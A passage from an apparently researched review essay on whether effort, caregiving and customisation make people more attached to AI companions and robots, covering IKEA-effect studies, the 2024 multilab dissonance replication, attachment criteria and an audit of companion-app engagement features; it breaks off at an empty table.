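The writing exercise is good evidence that the effect involves how people see themselves, because the researchers assigned it at random. But it does not show that pride is the cause. People who feel secure may also have less need to justify wasted effort, so dissonance theory can explain the same result. In the loom-band experiment, which used a different measure of pride, pride did not account for the higher bids.

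Sarstedt and colleagues instead favour psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is "mine", whoever legally owns it. Earlier theorists proposed that this feeling develops when people control something, get to know it well and invest themselves in it. Students who had made a bracelet reported a much stronger feeling of ownership, which explained part of the increase in their bids. In another experiment in Barth's dissertation, people who had designed a thermos mug offered less money for it after other customers criticised it, but they felt just as strongly that it was theirs. If the same is true of companions, a user whose friends mock a character may become less willing to pay for it but still feel just as strongly that it is their own.

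The evidence that ownership explains the effect also has gaps. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood told 64 children that the monsters they had made would stay on the museum wall, and the children still valued them above identical copies. The children may have felt that the monsters were theirs anyway. Walasek and colleagues found that building increased feelings of ownership, but in their butterfly experiment these feelings did not significantly explain the higher prices.

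Everyone built the standard boxes and Lego sets to the same instructions, so a better fit to personal taste cannot explain those results. Fit probably matters a great deal when people can make choices. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring IKEA effect in self-expressive mass customization*, studied products that buyers could personalise and identified self-expression as the reason more choice made buyers value the result more.

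The experiments support pride and ownership more than effort justification as explanations. They don't show whether pride or ownership matters more, and both may contribute, since people can be proud of something partly because it is theirs.

### From furniture to companions

Bidding more for a storage box is very different from being attached to it. In the butterfly experiment, Walasek and colleagues also asked participants how emotionally attached they felt to the butterfly and how far it was part of who they were. Building the butterfly increased the sense that it was part of them, but did not significantly increase emotional attachment. In earlier research, the sense that a cherished possession was part of oneself predicted how much people grieved over losing it. Robots make a better test, because a wooden butterfly gives people little to become attached to.

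In 2009, Victoria Groom and colleagues had people assemble a humanoid or car-shaped robot and then play a game with either that robot or another one. People preferred the personality of a robot they had assembled and saw it more as an extension of themselves.

Sun and Sundar (2016), in *Psychological importance of human agency*, ran a similar experiment with 80 students and a small humanoid robot. According to TechRadar's *The IKEA effect*, some students helped to set up the robot by adding a battery and configuring its software, while others watched a researcher do it. The students then interacted with the robot for a few minutes and watched it dance. Those who had helped to set it up tended to rate it more favourably. They had not designed the robot to their own taste, so fit is an unlikely explanation. But according to Penn State, where the researchers worked, too much aggravation during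 assembly made people rate the robot more negatively. If effort justification were at work, aggravation should have improved the ratings, at least up to the point where people give up.

With an AI companion, it is much harder to separate the effect of building it from the effect of its suiting the user's tastes. Suppose a user spends an evening writing a character with a dry sense of humour and an interest in chess, and a month later is very fond of it. They may be fond of it because they made it, or because they like dry humour and chess. To find out, researchers could give the same character to a second user with the same tastes who had done none of the writing. If both became equally fond of it, the writing would have added nothing.

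*I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) studied people who had customised social AI. Participants described interactions that felt warmer and more natural than those with the default system, and some said they felt more attached. Many also talked about the AI as something they had built, and one was excited to create something "that is mine from the ground up". These accounts help explain why people customise, but they cannot show that the work caused the attachment, which could also have come from the warmer interactions.

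An experiment with apps for changing habits comes closer to separating the two. In *Vibe Interventions* (2026), some participants received an AI-generated app tailored to their profile, and others received an untailored one. Tailoring increased psychological ownership even though participants had done nothing except provide the profile. Letting people shape the app themselves made it more mentally demanding and lowered their sense of ownership, whether or not the app was already tailored. The researchers suggest that people felt the app was theirs because they recognised their own values in it.

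The habit-app result challenges the idea that companion makers should require effort from users. If an app can learn what someone likes from a short profile or a few conversations, it may make the companion feel like theirs with almost no effort on their part. The result may not fully apply to companions, because people use a habit app to get something done, whereas writing a character can be a pleasure in itself. Still, it suggests that surveys attributing attachment to the work of customising may be measuring how well the companion suits its user.

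### Work that never ends

Assembling a storage box has a clear end, but caring for a companion has no obvious one. If the IKEA effect depends on completion, it should therefore apply to some demands for effort much more than others. The table gives the average bids from the experiments in which people stopped early or undid their work.

| Product | Finished | Stopped early | Finished, then taken apart | Ready-made |
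|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego set | $0.84 | Not tested | $0.43 | $0.32 |
| Storage box | $1.46 | $0.59 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Loom band | €2.06 | €1.53 | €0.66 | €0.29 |

The loom-band figures come from Barth. In these groups, all the students who worked on a bracelet had heard that a jewellery company might produce the best designs. Those who finished bid somewhat more than the €1.65 bid by builders who had not heard this, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students who had to stop halfway did not bid significantly less than those who finished, and they bid far more than students with a ready-made bracelet. So the evidence that unfinished work adds no value is weak. In both experiments where people took their work apart, they bid much less, which suggests that having something to show for the work matters more than finishing it.

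A user who writes a companion's personality creates a character who can talk. Training may also produce something lasting, if the companion remembers its lessons. Feeding may not, because the pet is hungry again the next day. For the owner, this is rather like building a Lego set every morning and finding it in pieces every night. Makers can avoid this by having each meal contribute to lasting growth, as with Sweekar, which gets taller as it is fed.

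People may also get satisfaction from upkeep without finishing anything. *Deco* (2026), a project that turns cherished objects into AI companions, interviewed people about what they would want from one and concluded that feeding rituals and daily care give users a sense of agency and competence. This resembles the pride that Mochon and colleagues measured, but it comes from doing something well each day rather than from completing it. Most participants were attached to the original object because of their history with it, and a shared history can keep growing without being completed.

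Effort can also keep people involved through a sense of obligation. Some participants in *I wanted it to feel more personal* felt responsible for maintaining, refining or continuing to use their AI because they had put so much into it. This could equally be a sign of attachment or of lock-in. Asking participants whether they would be relieved if someone else took over the maintenance would help distinguish the two.

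The experiments are a poor guide to what happens when a company destroys a user's work, for example by wiping a companion's memory. Someone who takes apart a Lego helicopter and then bids on it is bidding for loose pieces. A low bid shows that the pieces are worth little to them, but it doesn't measure how much they miss the helicopter. Similarly, a Replika user might refuse to pay for an altered companion because they were so attached to the old one.

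## The 39-laboratory replication of a dissonance experiment

Only a few small experiments test effort justification directly. Much of its credibility comes from cognitive dissonance theory, which psychologists have tested far more often by having people argue against their own view, a method called induced compliance. In 2024 the largest experiment using this method confirmed one of the theory's predictions and contradicted another.

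### From a paid lie to a free choice

Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 experiment, in which some students lied about a boring task for $1 or $20, is the most famous example. Male students at Stanford University spent an hour on tedious tasks, such as giving wooden pegs a quarter turn. Afterwards an interviewer asked each student how interesting the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who had not lied, −0.05 among those paid $20 and +1.35 among those paid $1.

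These ratings fit the theory, but each group had only 20 people, and a large payment can affect people in other ways. A student offered $20, a substantial sum in 1959, might have suspected a trick. Later researchers therefore varied choice instead of money. In the usual version, everyone writes a short essay supporting something they oppose. The experimenter reminds half of them that they are free to refuse (high choice) and tells the other half to write (low choice). If dissonance depends on choice, the high-choice group should change their minds more.

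In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper ran such an experiment with 30 students who opposed a ban on alcohol at their university. Ten chose to write in favour of the ban, ten were told to write in favour of it, and ten chose to write against it. Those who chose to argue for the ban moved towards it by about 2.4 standard deviations more than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.4), a bigger gap than the one between the average heights of men and women.

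### Essays in favour of higher fees

In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated this experiment, with some improvements, on a far larger scale. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 participants. The study was a registered replication, meaning that reviewers approved the methods and analysis before anyone collected data.

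The essay topic had to be something students disliked and cared about. The researchers tested 15 possible university policies at some of the laboratories and chose a rise in tuition fees. Two laboratories where this topic was unsuitable used harder exams and classes at 6 a.m. instead.

Each student sat at a computer in a cubicle and did an unrelated task first. The computer then explained that a university committee was considering a substantial rise in fees and wanted arguments from students. The researchers had randomly assigned each student to one of three conditions:

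- High choice: the student had to argue in favour of the rise. The experimenter said that it was "completely up to you", waited for the student to agree aloud, and provided a consent form to sign.
- Low choice: the student had to write the same essay, but the experimenter simply told them to begin.
- Neutral essay: the student had the same freedom to refuse as in the high-choice condition, but suggested other policies for future committees to look into.

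Students had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs. They then rated how much they agreed that the university should raise its fees, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). At most laboratories, they had answered the same question at least a week earlier, so the researchers could also measure how much each person's answer had changed.

Dissonance theory predicts that the high-choice group will end up more favourable to the rise than the low-choice and neutral groups. Vaidis and colleagues needed 1,760 people to have a 95% chance of detecting differences as small as 0.20 and 0.25 standard deviations. They had 3,822 for the main comparisons and 2,724 for the comparisons of change, after excluding people who had guessed the study's purpose, people who did not plan to be at the same university the next year, and one laboratory where more than half of the participants refused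 or had their session disrupted.

The reminder about choice made students feel freer to refuse, as intended. On a scale from 1 to 9, students in the high-choice group rated that freedom at 6.50 on average, compared with 4.44 in the low-choice group, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.84).

The table gives the differences in attitude, also in standard deviations, with their 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means the high-choice group favoured the policy more.

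| Measure | High choice compared with low choice | High choice compared with neutral essay |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude after the essay | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) | 0.26 (0.18 to 0.34) |
| Change in attitude | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.11) | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.41) |
| Attitude after the essay, compliant writers only | 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.09) | 0.31 (0.23 to 0.40) |
| Change in attitude, compliant writers only | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.44) |
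| Average of four attitude questions | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.04) | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.33) |

The rows for compliant writers leave out students who refused to write or did not follow the essay instructions. Earlier researchers usually excluded such people, but excluding them can create a false effect, because people with the strongest views are the most likely to refuse and the least likely to change their minds.

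Freedom to refuse made no detectable difference to attitudes. The interval for change in attitude includes effects of at most about a fifth of a point on the nine-point scale. That is far smaller than the 1983 result and well below the averages of 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations that two reviews of earlier studies found. The results did not vary significantly between laboratories, even though some of the researchers had found the effect before.

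Arguing for the rise changed people's minds a little, whether or not the experimenter had stressed that they had a choice. The high-choice group moved 1.00 point towards the policy and the low-choice group 0.97. But the neutral group moved 0.47 points without arguing for higher fees, so the essay accounts for only about half a point. The high-choice group still strongly opposed the rise, with an average rating of 2.60 out of 9.

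### Whether dissonance caused the change

Sleegers, one of the two lead researchers, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the effect of the essay tends to support the core of dissonance theory. But other theories predict it too. People who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find some of them convincing, which psychologists call self-persuasion. According to self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s, people partly infer their own opinions from what they do, as an outsider would.

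Vaidis and colleagues looked for signs of dissonance by asking students how they had felt while writing. The high-choice group reported feeling more uncomfortable than the neutral group, by 0.22 standard deviations (0.14 to 0.30), and more conflicted, by 0.58 (0.49 to 0.66). Self-perception theory doesn't predict these differences. But the low-choice group reported just as much of both feelings as the high-choice group.

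Within the high-choice group, the students who reported the most discomfort were the least favourable to the rise. If discomfort pushes people to change their minds, they might have been the most favourable. But changing one's mind is also supposed to relieve discomfort, and the students described their feelings only after rating the policy, so those who had come to favour it may have remembered the task as less unpleasant. Vaidis and colleagues note that researchers disagree about which pattern to expect, and if dissonance theory fits either one, finding one of them gives it little support.

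### Objections from other dissonance researchers

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who have long worked on dissonance, objected that the low-choice group had too much choice. Its average rating of 4.44 was close to the midpoint of the scale, so these students still felt fairly free to refuse. They may therefore have felt dissonance too, which would explain why both groups changed by the same amount.

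Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, checked this objection against 61 earlier studies that had measured perceived choice. The replication's low-choice group did feel freer than most low-choice groups in those studies. But in nine of the studies the low-choice group had felt even freer, and the researchers had interpreted the results as support for the theory. Sleegers and colleagues also argue that such studies are too small to trust, which weakens this reply. A better reply is that the replication's low-choice and high-choice groups differed by about two points in how free they felt. If attitude change increases steadily with choice, so large a sample should have shown some difference in attitude change between them. The objection holds only if dissonance reaches full strength at some moderate level of choice, and researchers have never agreed on whether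 it does.

Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data by how free each student had felt, regardless of what the experimenter had told them. Students who wrote in favour of the policy moved their attitudes towards the essay's position only if they reported high freedom of choice. The theory predicts this, but how free students felt was not randomly assigned. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that students with strong views may have both felt less free and been harder to persuade. The change in attitude may also have made students feel freer, since they rated their freedom after rating the policy, and someone who has come to see the point of higher fees may feel less pressure in retrospect.

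In another objection, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones argued that the unrelated task at the start could have made the relevant thoughts seem less important, leaving participants with less conflict to resolve. But students had rated the essay topic as important when the researchers were choosing it, and Sleegers and colleagues reply that the task should have affected both groups equally. They add that people are nearly always doing something beforehand, such as washing dishes or feeding a baby. If a short task can prevent dissonance from changing attitudes, such change must be rare in ordinary life, and even rarer when someone feeds a digital pet during a bus ride.

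Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also suggested that students might have blamed their discomfort on the COVID-19 precautions or on a nervous experimenter. Sleegers and colleagues reply that the precautions should then have stopped the essay from changing attitudes at all, yet attitudes did change. The preprint *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* criticizes the replication for not mentioning a pilot test. The replication team had tested the topics in advance, but testing the whole procedure might have revealed how free the low-choice group felt.

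Sleegers and colleagues accept that their study does not refute cognitive dissonance theory, because it tested one widely used method and other methods may provide good evidence. But they warn that if researchers explain away every failure, no result could count against the theory.

Their reply includes a survey of 104 earlier experiments that used essays and varied how much choice participants had. The average experiment had about 17 people in each condition, and none had more than 70. If the true effect were 0.43 standard deviations, a typical size in social psychology, an experiment with two groups of 17 would have a little over a 20% chance of detecting it. At that effect size, such experiments should fail much more often than they succeed, so either the true effect is unusually large or many failures went unpublished. After the 2024 result, the second explanation is much more likely.

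Averages across countries could still hide an effect that exists only in some cultures. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* sets out a plan to use the same data to test whether the effect is stronger in individualistic countries.

### Free choices and a failed prophecy

Dissonance theory also predicts that choosing between two things makes people like the chosen one more and the rejected one less. In the free-choice method, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate all the items again. The gap between the two items' ratings usually grows.

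In 2010 the economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen showed that the gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected options can grow even if choosing doesn't change people's preferences, because ratings are imprecise. Suppose someone's real liking for two posters is 6 and 4 out of 10, but they first rate both as 5. They then choose the one they really prefer. If their second ratings are accurate, the gap grows from 0 to 2 although their tastes haven't changed. As Johansson (2013) explains, the choice reveals a preference that the first ratings didn't capture, so any random error in the ratings is likely to shift the later ones in the direction of the choice.

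One solution is to have a comparison group rate everything twice before choosing. The gap grows in this group too, but the choice cannot be the cause, so researchers can subtract this growth from the growth in the usual procedure. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the error and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. So choosing something seems to make people like it somewhat more. This may help a companion app that lets users pick a character from a menu, though picking takes hardly any effort.

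The theory's best-known story comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and predicted a great flood for December 1954. She expected flying saucers to rescue believers, and some members had given up jobs or possessions. According to the book, when no flood came, the most committed members kept their beliefs and began seeking converts. If that account is accurate, it would be a case of sacrifice deepening an attachment.

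Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly opened archives to argue that nearly the reverse happened. The group had sought converts well before the date, and afterwards Martin recanted and it soon broke up. Kelly also found that the researchers had interfered heavily, for example by inventing psychic messages, and argues that they knew their account was false. In the book's favour, Martin went on reporting messages from spiritual beings for decades, so her wider beliefs clearly survived. Still, a single group with several researchers secretly inside it was always weak evidence, and Kelly's findings leave little reason to rely on it.

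Other research on dissonance has replicated better. Buttlar and colleagues point to a 2024 registered replication that supported work on the "meat paradox", the conflict people feel when they care about animals but also eat them.

### What this means for effort and attachment

The 2024 replication does not directly contradict the initiation experiments. Its participants argued for a policy they disliked, whereas the women in Aronson and Mills's experiment did something embarrassing to join a group. All of those women could have refused, so the experiment never tested whether choice matters, and its result could be right even if choice has no effect.

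The replication weakens the indirect case for effort justification. Psychologists could once cite many essay experiments as evidence that people readily change their attitudes to justify what they have freely done. Those experiments now look unreliable, and they used similarly small groups to the research on initiations.

If choice matters less than researchers believed, effort justification might apply even to users who log in out of guilt because their companion puts heavy pressure on them. But students in the low-choice group only received a polite instruction and still felt moderately free, so the replication cannot show what happens to people who feel trapped.

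Even if dissonance caused the whole effect of writing the essay, it shifted students' attitudes by only about half a point on a nine-point scale, and they still disliked the policy minutes later. A bond that makes someone seek comfort from a companion and grieve its loss is a much larger change. It would have to build up over weeks, and the replication does not show that repeating the essay would keep adding to its effect.

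Self-persuasion may explain attachment to some companions better than dissonance does. A user who reassures an anxious chatbot by typing out why they enjoy its company is also composing arguments for liking it. They might convince themselves even if they found the conversation pleasant and had no effort to justify. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have some users write reassuring messages and others do an equally tedious chore that involves no kind words. If dissonance is responsible, both tasks should increase attachment, but if self-persuasion is, the messages should increase it more.

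## Experiments in which people take care of a robot or chatbot

Digital pets need care, unlike furniture kits and student essays. To test whether giving care makes people fonder of a machine, researchers have to control who gives it. Several experiments have done this with robots and chatbots. The results were mixed, and most of the experiments measured something weaker than attachment.

### Playing the doctor or the patient

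Kim, Park and Sundar (2013), in *Caregiving role in human-robot interaction*, gave 60 college students one of two roles with a social robot. Some students played an eye doctor treating the robot, and the others played patients whose doctor was the robot.

Students thought more highly of the robot when it had cared for them than when they had cared for it. The cared-for students' sense of benefiting from the relationship statistically explained why they were more satisfied with it and trusted the robot more. Their stronger feeling of being in somebody's company explained why they found the robot more humanlike and intelligent.

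If looking after a machine made people value it, the participants who played doctor should have liked the robot more than those who played patient. But this was a weak test of effort, because pretending to be an eye doctor probably takes no more effort than pretending to be a patient. The roles also differed in status and usefulness, and a robot may seem cleverer when it plays a doctor simply because people expect doctors to be clever. The result does suggest a risk for designers, since users who only give care may feel they get little in return.

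Kim, Kian and Takahashi (2025), in *Converging in Companionship, Diverging in Interaction*, compared two social robots already on sale, one South Korean and one Japanese. They found that one is designed to care for its user and the other to be cared for. The robots also differ in how much they talk and whether they invite touch, so a difference in their owners' attachment would not show that caregiving caused it.

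### Two weeks with Vincent

*Caring for Vincent* (Lee, Ackermans and colleagues, 2019) reports a longer experiment on whether caring for a chatbot on Facebook Messenger could increase self-compassion. Self-compassion means being kind to oneself, keeping one's feelings in proportion and recognising that other people struggle too. The researchers recruited 67 people, aged 25 on average, through a Dutch university. They ranked the participants by self-compassion and assigned them alternately to two versions of the bot, so that both groups started at the same level.

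One version of Vincent looked after the user, for example by suggesting that they write themselves a supportive message. The other version needed the user's care. It confessed that it had forgotten to pay its server fee, and later admitted that it had lied and was running out of money because nobody would give it a job. It also asked users whether it was the dumbest bot they had ever seen.

The table shows average self-compassion on a five-point scale. It leaves out three people who barely took part, which leaves 32 in each group.

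| Version | Before | After | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent cares for the user | 3.135 | 3.180 | 0.045 | 0.286 |
| The user cares for Vincent | 3.137 | 3.257 | 0.120 | 0.029 |

Only the users who cared for Vincent gained significantly, but the two groups' gains differed by only 0.075 points. This difference was not significant (p = 0.449), and the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.27, so the result does not show that caring for Vincent worked better. The gain among users who cared for Vincent was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

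Lee and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the needy version of Vincent was more effective, and suggest that it gave people more practice at self-compassion. They counted 57 self-compassionate remarks in messages to the needy version, such as telling it that everyone makes mistakes, and only 10 in messages to the other version. Many users were less gentle and advised it to plan better next time.

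The researchers also found larger gains among people who had started with low self-compassion. Such people often score higher on a second test anyway, because some of them scored low the first time by chance. Lee and colleagues reject this explanation, saying that the scores of people who started high did not fall, but their test statistic indicates a slight fall.

Self-compassion benefits the carer but is only weak evidence about the bond. The researchers came closer to measuring the bond when they asked users to rate how much they identified with Vincent on a seven-point scale. Users who had cared for it averaged 3.48 and the others 3.06, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 1.2 points, so caring for Vincent may have brought people noticeably closer to it or made no difference.

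Some users in both groups made comments that sounded like the beginnings of attachment. Among those who had looked after Vincent, one missed it when it started a conversation late, and another was furious that it had joked about maintenance on its server and then ignored a warning that it might die. Among users of the version that gave care, one asked "can I keep him?" and another noticed Vincent's absence after two weeks of daily chats.

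The experiment also did not vary effort much. Both versions required users to return every day and type in a password, and both groups received payment. Users spent an average of 36 minutes with Vincent over the two weeks, or about two and a half minutes a day. Those who cared for it wrote less than the others, averaging 94 words compared with 112. So even a clear difference in closeness would have been evidence about the carer's role rather than about effort.

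### A robot that demands attention

The result most favourable to the idea that demands strengthen a bond comes from an experiment in *Eliciting Caregiving Behavior in Dyadic Human-Robot Attachment-Like Interactions*. Adults interacted with a "needy" robot that often demanded attention and a more independent one that demanded far less. They gave the needy robot more care, preferred it, and showed more positive feelings towards it.

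The result of this experiment can be explained without effort justification, which requires the work to be unpleasant. A robot that asks for attention more often also gives people more to do and more chances to see it respond. Participants may have liked the extra contact, or enjoyed finding that they could settle the robot. They may have felt sorry for it, or found the independent robot dull. The experiment also does not show how people would feel about the same demands after three months, although a company could cite it to justify a clingy digital pet.

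Xu and colleagues (2025) addressed the question directly in *Does Care Lead to Bonds?*, a study of people's care for robots. According to *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026), Xu and colleagues measured how close people felt to the robot, how socially attractive they found it and whether they wanted to interact with it again. They also measured how much people hesitated to replace the robot and how much effort they put into a task it requested.

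Hesitation to replace the robot is the most relevant of these measures because it can help distinguish attachment from liking. But people who have known a robot for less than an afternoon may also hesitate out of politeness, or because they would have to start again with a new one. The task treats effort as a result of the bond rather than its cause.

The study took place in a single laboratory session, which is too short to show whether a bond will last, so Khan and Blagrove conclude that there was "no relationship to classify". This conclusion is about the study's design and does not mean that caring for the robot had no effect.

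Research with children is at an earlier stage. In *Exploring Children's Preferences for Taking Care of a Social Robot*, Cagiltay, Michaelis and colleagues (2022) cite earlier studies suggesting that activities such as tucking a robot in at night can strengthen a child's relationship with it. They explored possible caretaking activities with 10 children and compared care that supports the relationship with care that serves a practical purpose. A study of this size can help designers choose activities, but it is too small to establish whether caretaking deepens a bond.

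Care for a robot can be practical or affectionate. Charging it is practical, because it stops working otherwise. Tucking it in does nothing for the machine, so a child who does this is treating the robot as something that can be comfortable. Many chores in companion apps are practical only because the designer made them so. Designers make a digital pet get hungry, for instance, so that its owner will feed it.

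Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study what makes children aged 6 to 10 feel connected to a robot in a single interaction. They write that little is known about how such connections form.

### Whether the bonds are attachment

Khan and Blagrove argue that researchers who study robots have borrowed the words "attachment" and "bonding" from psychology without the criteria that define them. They rely on the psychologist Mary Ainsworth's distinction between attachment and other affectional bonds. An affectional bond lasts, matters to the person and concerns one particular figure. The person wants to stay close to that figure and suffers when separated from it. The bond is an attachment only if the figure also provides security, as a safe haven and a secure base.

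Khan and Blagrove turn these criteria into four questions to ask about any person and robot. The examples in the table come from studies they discuss, and each provides only part of the evidence needed.

| Question | Evidence needed | Partial example |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a tie? | The person keeps seeking contact for weeks, says the robot matters and is distressed by a real interruption | Users grieved when companion apps closed |
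| Is it selective? | The person prefers this robot to an equally good one of the same kind | Owners of Sony's AIBO robot dogs paid to have their own repaired |
| What does the robot regulate? | The robot's presence changes the person's bodily state, for example by reducing stress | Care-home residents had healthier stress-hormone levels after robotic seals arrived |
| Does it provide security? | The person seeks the robot under stress, or explores more when it is available | Children touched a robot more during a separation |

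A study can show attachment only if it finds a tie that is selective and gives the person a sense of security. Khan and Blagrove also define an "affective social bond", which requires a selective tie and some effect on the body but not a sense of security.

Few studies come close to either standard. In one that reported bonding, 16 people listened to two robot speeches of under three minutes each and rated whether they had felt a bond. None of the studies with the best physical evidence is among those with the best evidence of a relationship. The study of the seals in the care home, for example, had no comparison group, and the residents shared two robots, so it could not show that anyone was attached to a particular one. None of the studies that Khan and Blagrove classify meets their full standard for attachment.

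An earlier review by Mitchell and Jeon covered 30 studies of these relationships, all of which relied on what people said about their own feelings. Some researchers borrowed questionnaires about romantic love or customer service. Sixteen of the studies lasted less than a day, and only five lasted two months or longer.

Other researchers think the term "attachment" already fits. De Freitas finds all four markers of attachment among users of AI companions. According to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, he attributes the companions' appeal to instant access, steady affirmation and little risk of rejection, none of which requires much effort from the user.

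The disagreement is partly about what evidence is enough. Khan and Blagrove accept that users suffered real distress when apps shut down or changed a companion's personality, and they count De Freitas's research on this as evidence of an affectional tie. But the research did not offer users an equally good alternative. They also don't accept questionnaires as proof of security, because people can say that a companion comforts them even if they don't turn to it when something goes wrong.

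Mitchell and Jeon object that a strict definition of attachment would leave out most relationships with robots, because they are weak. They prefer a spectrum from weak to strong. Khan and Blagrove reply that comfort, preference for one partner and effects on the body depend on different mechanisms, so a person can have one without the others. For example, someone may calm down while stroking a robotic seal without caring which seal it is.

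Khan and Blagrove are right that a single score can hide such differences. But they deliberately avoid ranking one bond as stronger than another, so their categories alone cannot show whether effort deepens attachment. To find out, researchers would have to measure each part of attachment by degree, such as how much money it takes to persuade someone to swap their companion, or how quickly they turn to it after bad news.

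Khan and Blagrove also apply their procedure inconsistently. They say that an affectional tie requires distress at a real interruption, and they cite the lack of a distress measure when they reject a five-month study of toddlers and a robot. Yet they find such a tie in a study where 18 of 19 families still had the same robot after four years, although that study did not test for distress either, and families can keep a robot that long without being attached to it.

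Their test of selectivity suits robots better than apps. Someone might prefer their own robot dog to a copy with the same memories because their own has a scratched ear. But if a company moves a chatbot's personality and memories to another server, the copy is arguably the same companion, and its user would not notice the change. A better test for apps would compare the user's companion with another that is equally good company but has a different history.

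Another problem with studies of caring is that the bond may not be attachment. In attachment theory, babies are attached to their parents because parents provide security, and even a devoted parent does not normally seek protection from the baby. Someone who raises a digital pet is in the parent's position. They may mourn it and refuse to replace it without ever seeking comfort from it, and by Ainsworth's definition even a strong bond of this kind would not be attachment. A bond with a chatbot that both asks for comfort and gives it could meet the definition more easily.

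Better questionnaires may settle some of these disputes. Research@SMU (2026), a publication of Singapore Management University, describes an AI Attachment Scale that researchers developed in five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. Andree Hartanto, a professor at the university, says that without good measures it is hard to know whether researchers are studying attachment, dependency, liking or trust. But Khan and Blagrove point out that two questionnaires are now called the AI Attachment Scale, and that they divide attachment into different components. Two teams could therefore report different results on "AI attachment" because they measured different things.

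Reviews of the wider research on AI chatbots describe similar confusion. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, by Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, found that studies of problematic AI use have multiplied but lack a common framework. Yan (2026) examined 51 publications on chatbot use and dependence in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*. Of these, 22 reported original data, and he gave the evidence moderate weight in six and less weight in the other sixteen. Yan chose and assessed the publications alone and did not keep complete search records, so another reviewer might have sorted them differently.

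### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments varied how much work an AI companion demands and then tested whether users had become attached. The experiment with the needy robot comes closest, but its design can't separate the effects of the work, the extra contact and the apparent need. The experiment with Vincent kept daily contact similar in both groups, but the users who cared for Vincent did no more work than the others.

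Researchers could separate the effect of work from the effect of contact by pairing users. Suppose one user has to feed and clean a digital pet before it will play. Whenever this user does a chore, their partner's pet eats or washes by itself, with the same animation and happy greeting afterwards. Both users see the same events for the same length of time, but only one has to work. This would be easiest in a laboratory, since at home the second user might not watch.

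An experiment could separate the effect of effort from the effect of sympathy by giving half of the pairs pets that beg for food and the other half pets that only display a list of jobs. If the begging increased attachment and the jobs did not, the pet's apparent need would explain the attachment better than the effort would.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, each group needs about

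2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 174 people.

The threshold is 1.96 and the margin is 0.84, as in the calculation for the 1959 initiation experiment. If 30% of participants stopped answering questions before the end, researchers would need to recruit about 249 people per group.

An experiment on whether effort deepens attachment would also have to follow up the people who quit. Imagine 100 users of a demanding pet and 100 users of an easy one, and suppose the chores have no effect on attachment. In each group, half the users would score 6 out of 10 for attachment and half would score 2, for an average of 4. If 30 of the less attached users of the demanding pet then quit because of the chores, the remaining 70 would average about 4.9, and the chores would appear to have increased attachment. Random assignment does not prevent this mistake if the researchers measure only those who stay.

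Several weeks later, researchers could offer each user a small payment to swap their pet for one with the same level, looks and abilities that someone else had raised. If users of the demanding pet required more money to swap than users of the easy one, the work would have made their own pet harder to replace. Reluctance to swap could still be lock-in, so the researchers would also need to test for distress and security.

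Khan and Blagrove suggest testing for distress and security with methods that researchers have already used with babies and dogs. In the test for distress, the companion could stop responding for less than a minute and then recover. In the test for security, people could attempt an insoluble puzzle with their own companion present, with an unfamiliar one present, or alone. If their own companion gives them security, they should persist longest when it is there, even if it stays silent. The test for distress is harder to interpret because a companion that stops responding also looks broken. An upset user may miss the companion or may be annoyed that a device has failed.

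## Levels, streaks and daily tasks in companion apps

Nobody appears to have run an experiment like that, but companion apps already set their users daily tasks. Most of the techniques, such as points, levels, daily gifts and shops, come from mobile games. Each could make users fonder of a companion, or just reluctant to lose their progress.

### An audit of five apps

Rauh and colleagues compiled the most complete record of these techniques. They started with more than 130 companion apps, kept those that simulate relationships and let users customise the character, and chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

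In November 2025 a researcher tested each app in three scripted rounds. In the first round they opened an account and set up a character. In the second they explored what was available without paying, including settings, shops and mini-games. In the third they bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and then cancelled. They also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what it would send.

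Two researchers independently annotated the second and third rounds for each app, then compared notes. They ended up with 575 annotations, of which 276 concerned dark patterns and 171 concerned features that made the character seem human. Most of the others recorded sexual content, stereotypes or technical faults.

The table shows where the team found the features that matter most here.

| App | Relationship levels | Daily reward | Shop | Playing by appointment |
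|---|---|---|---|---|
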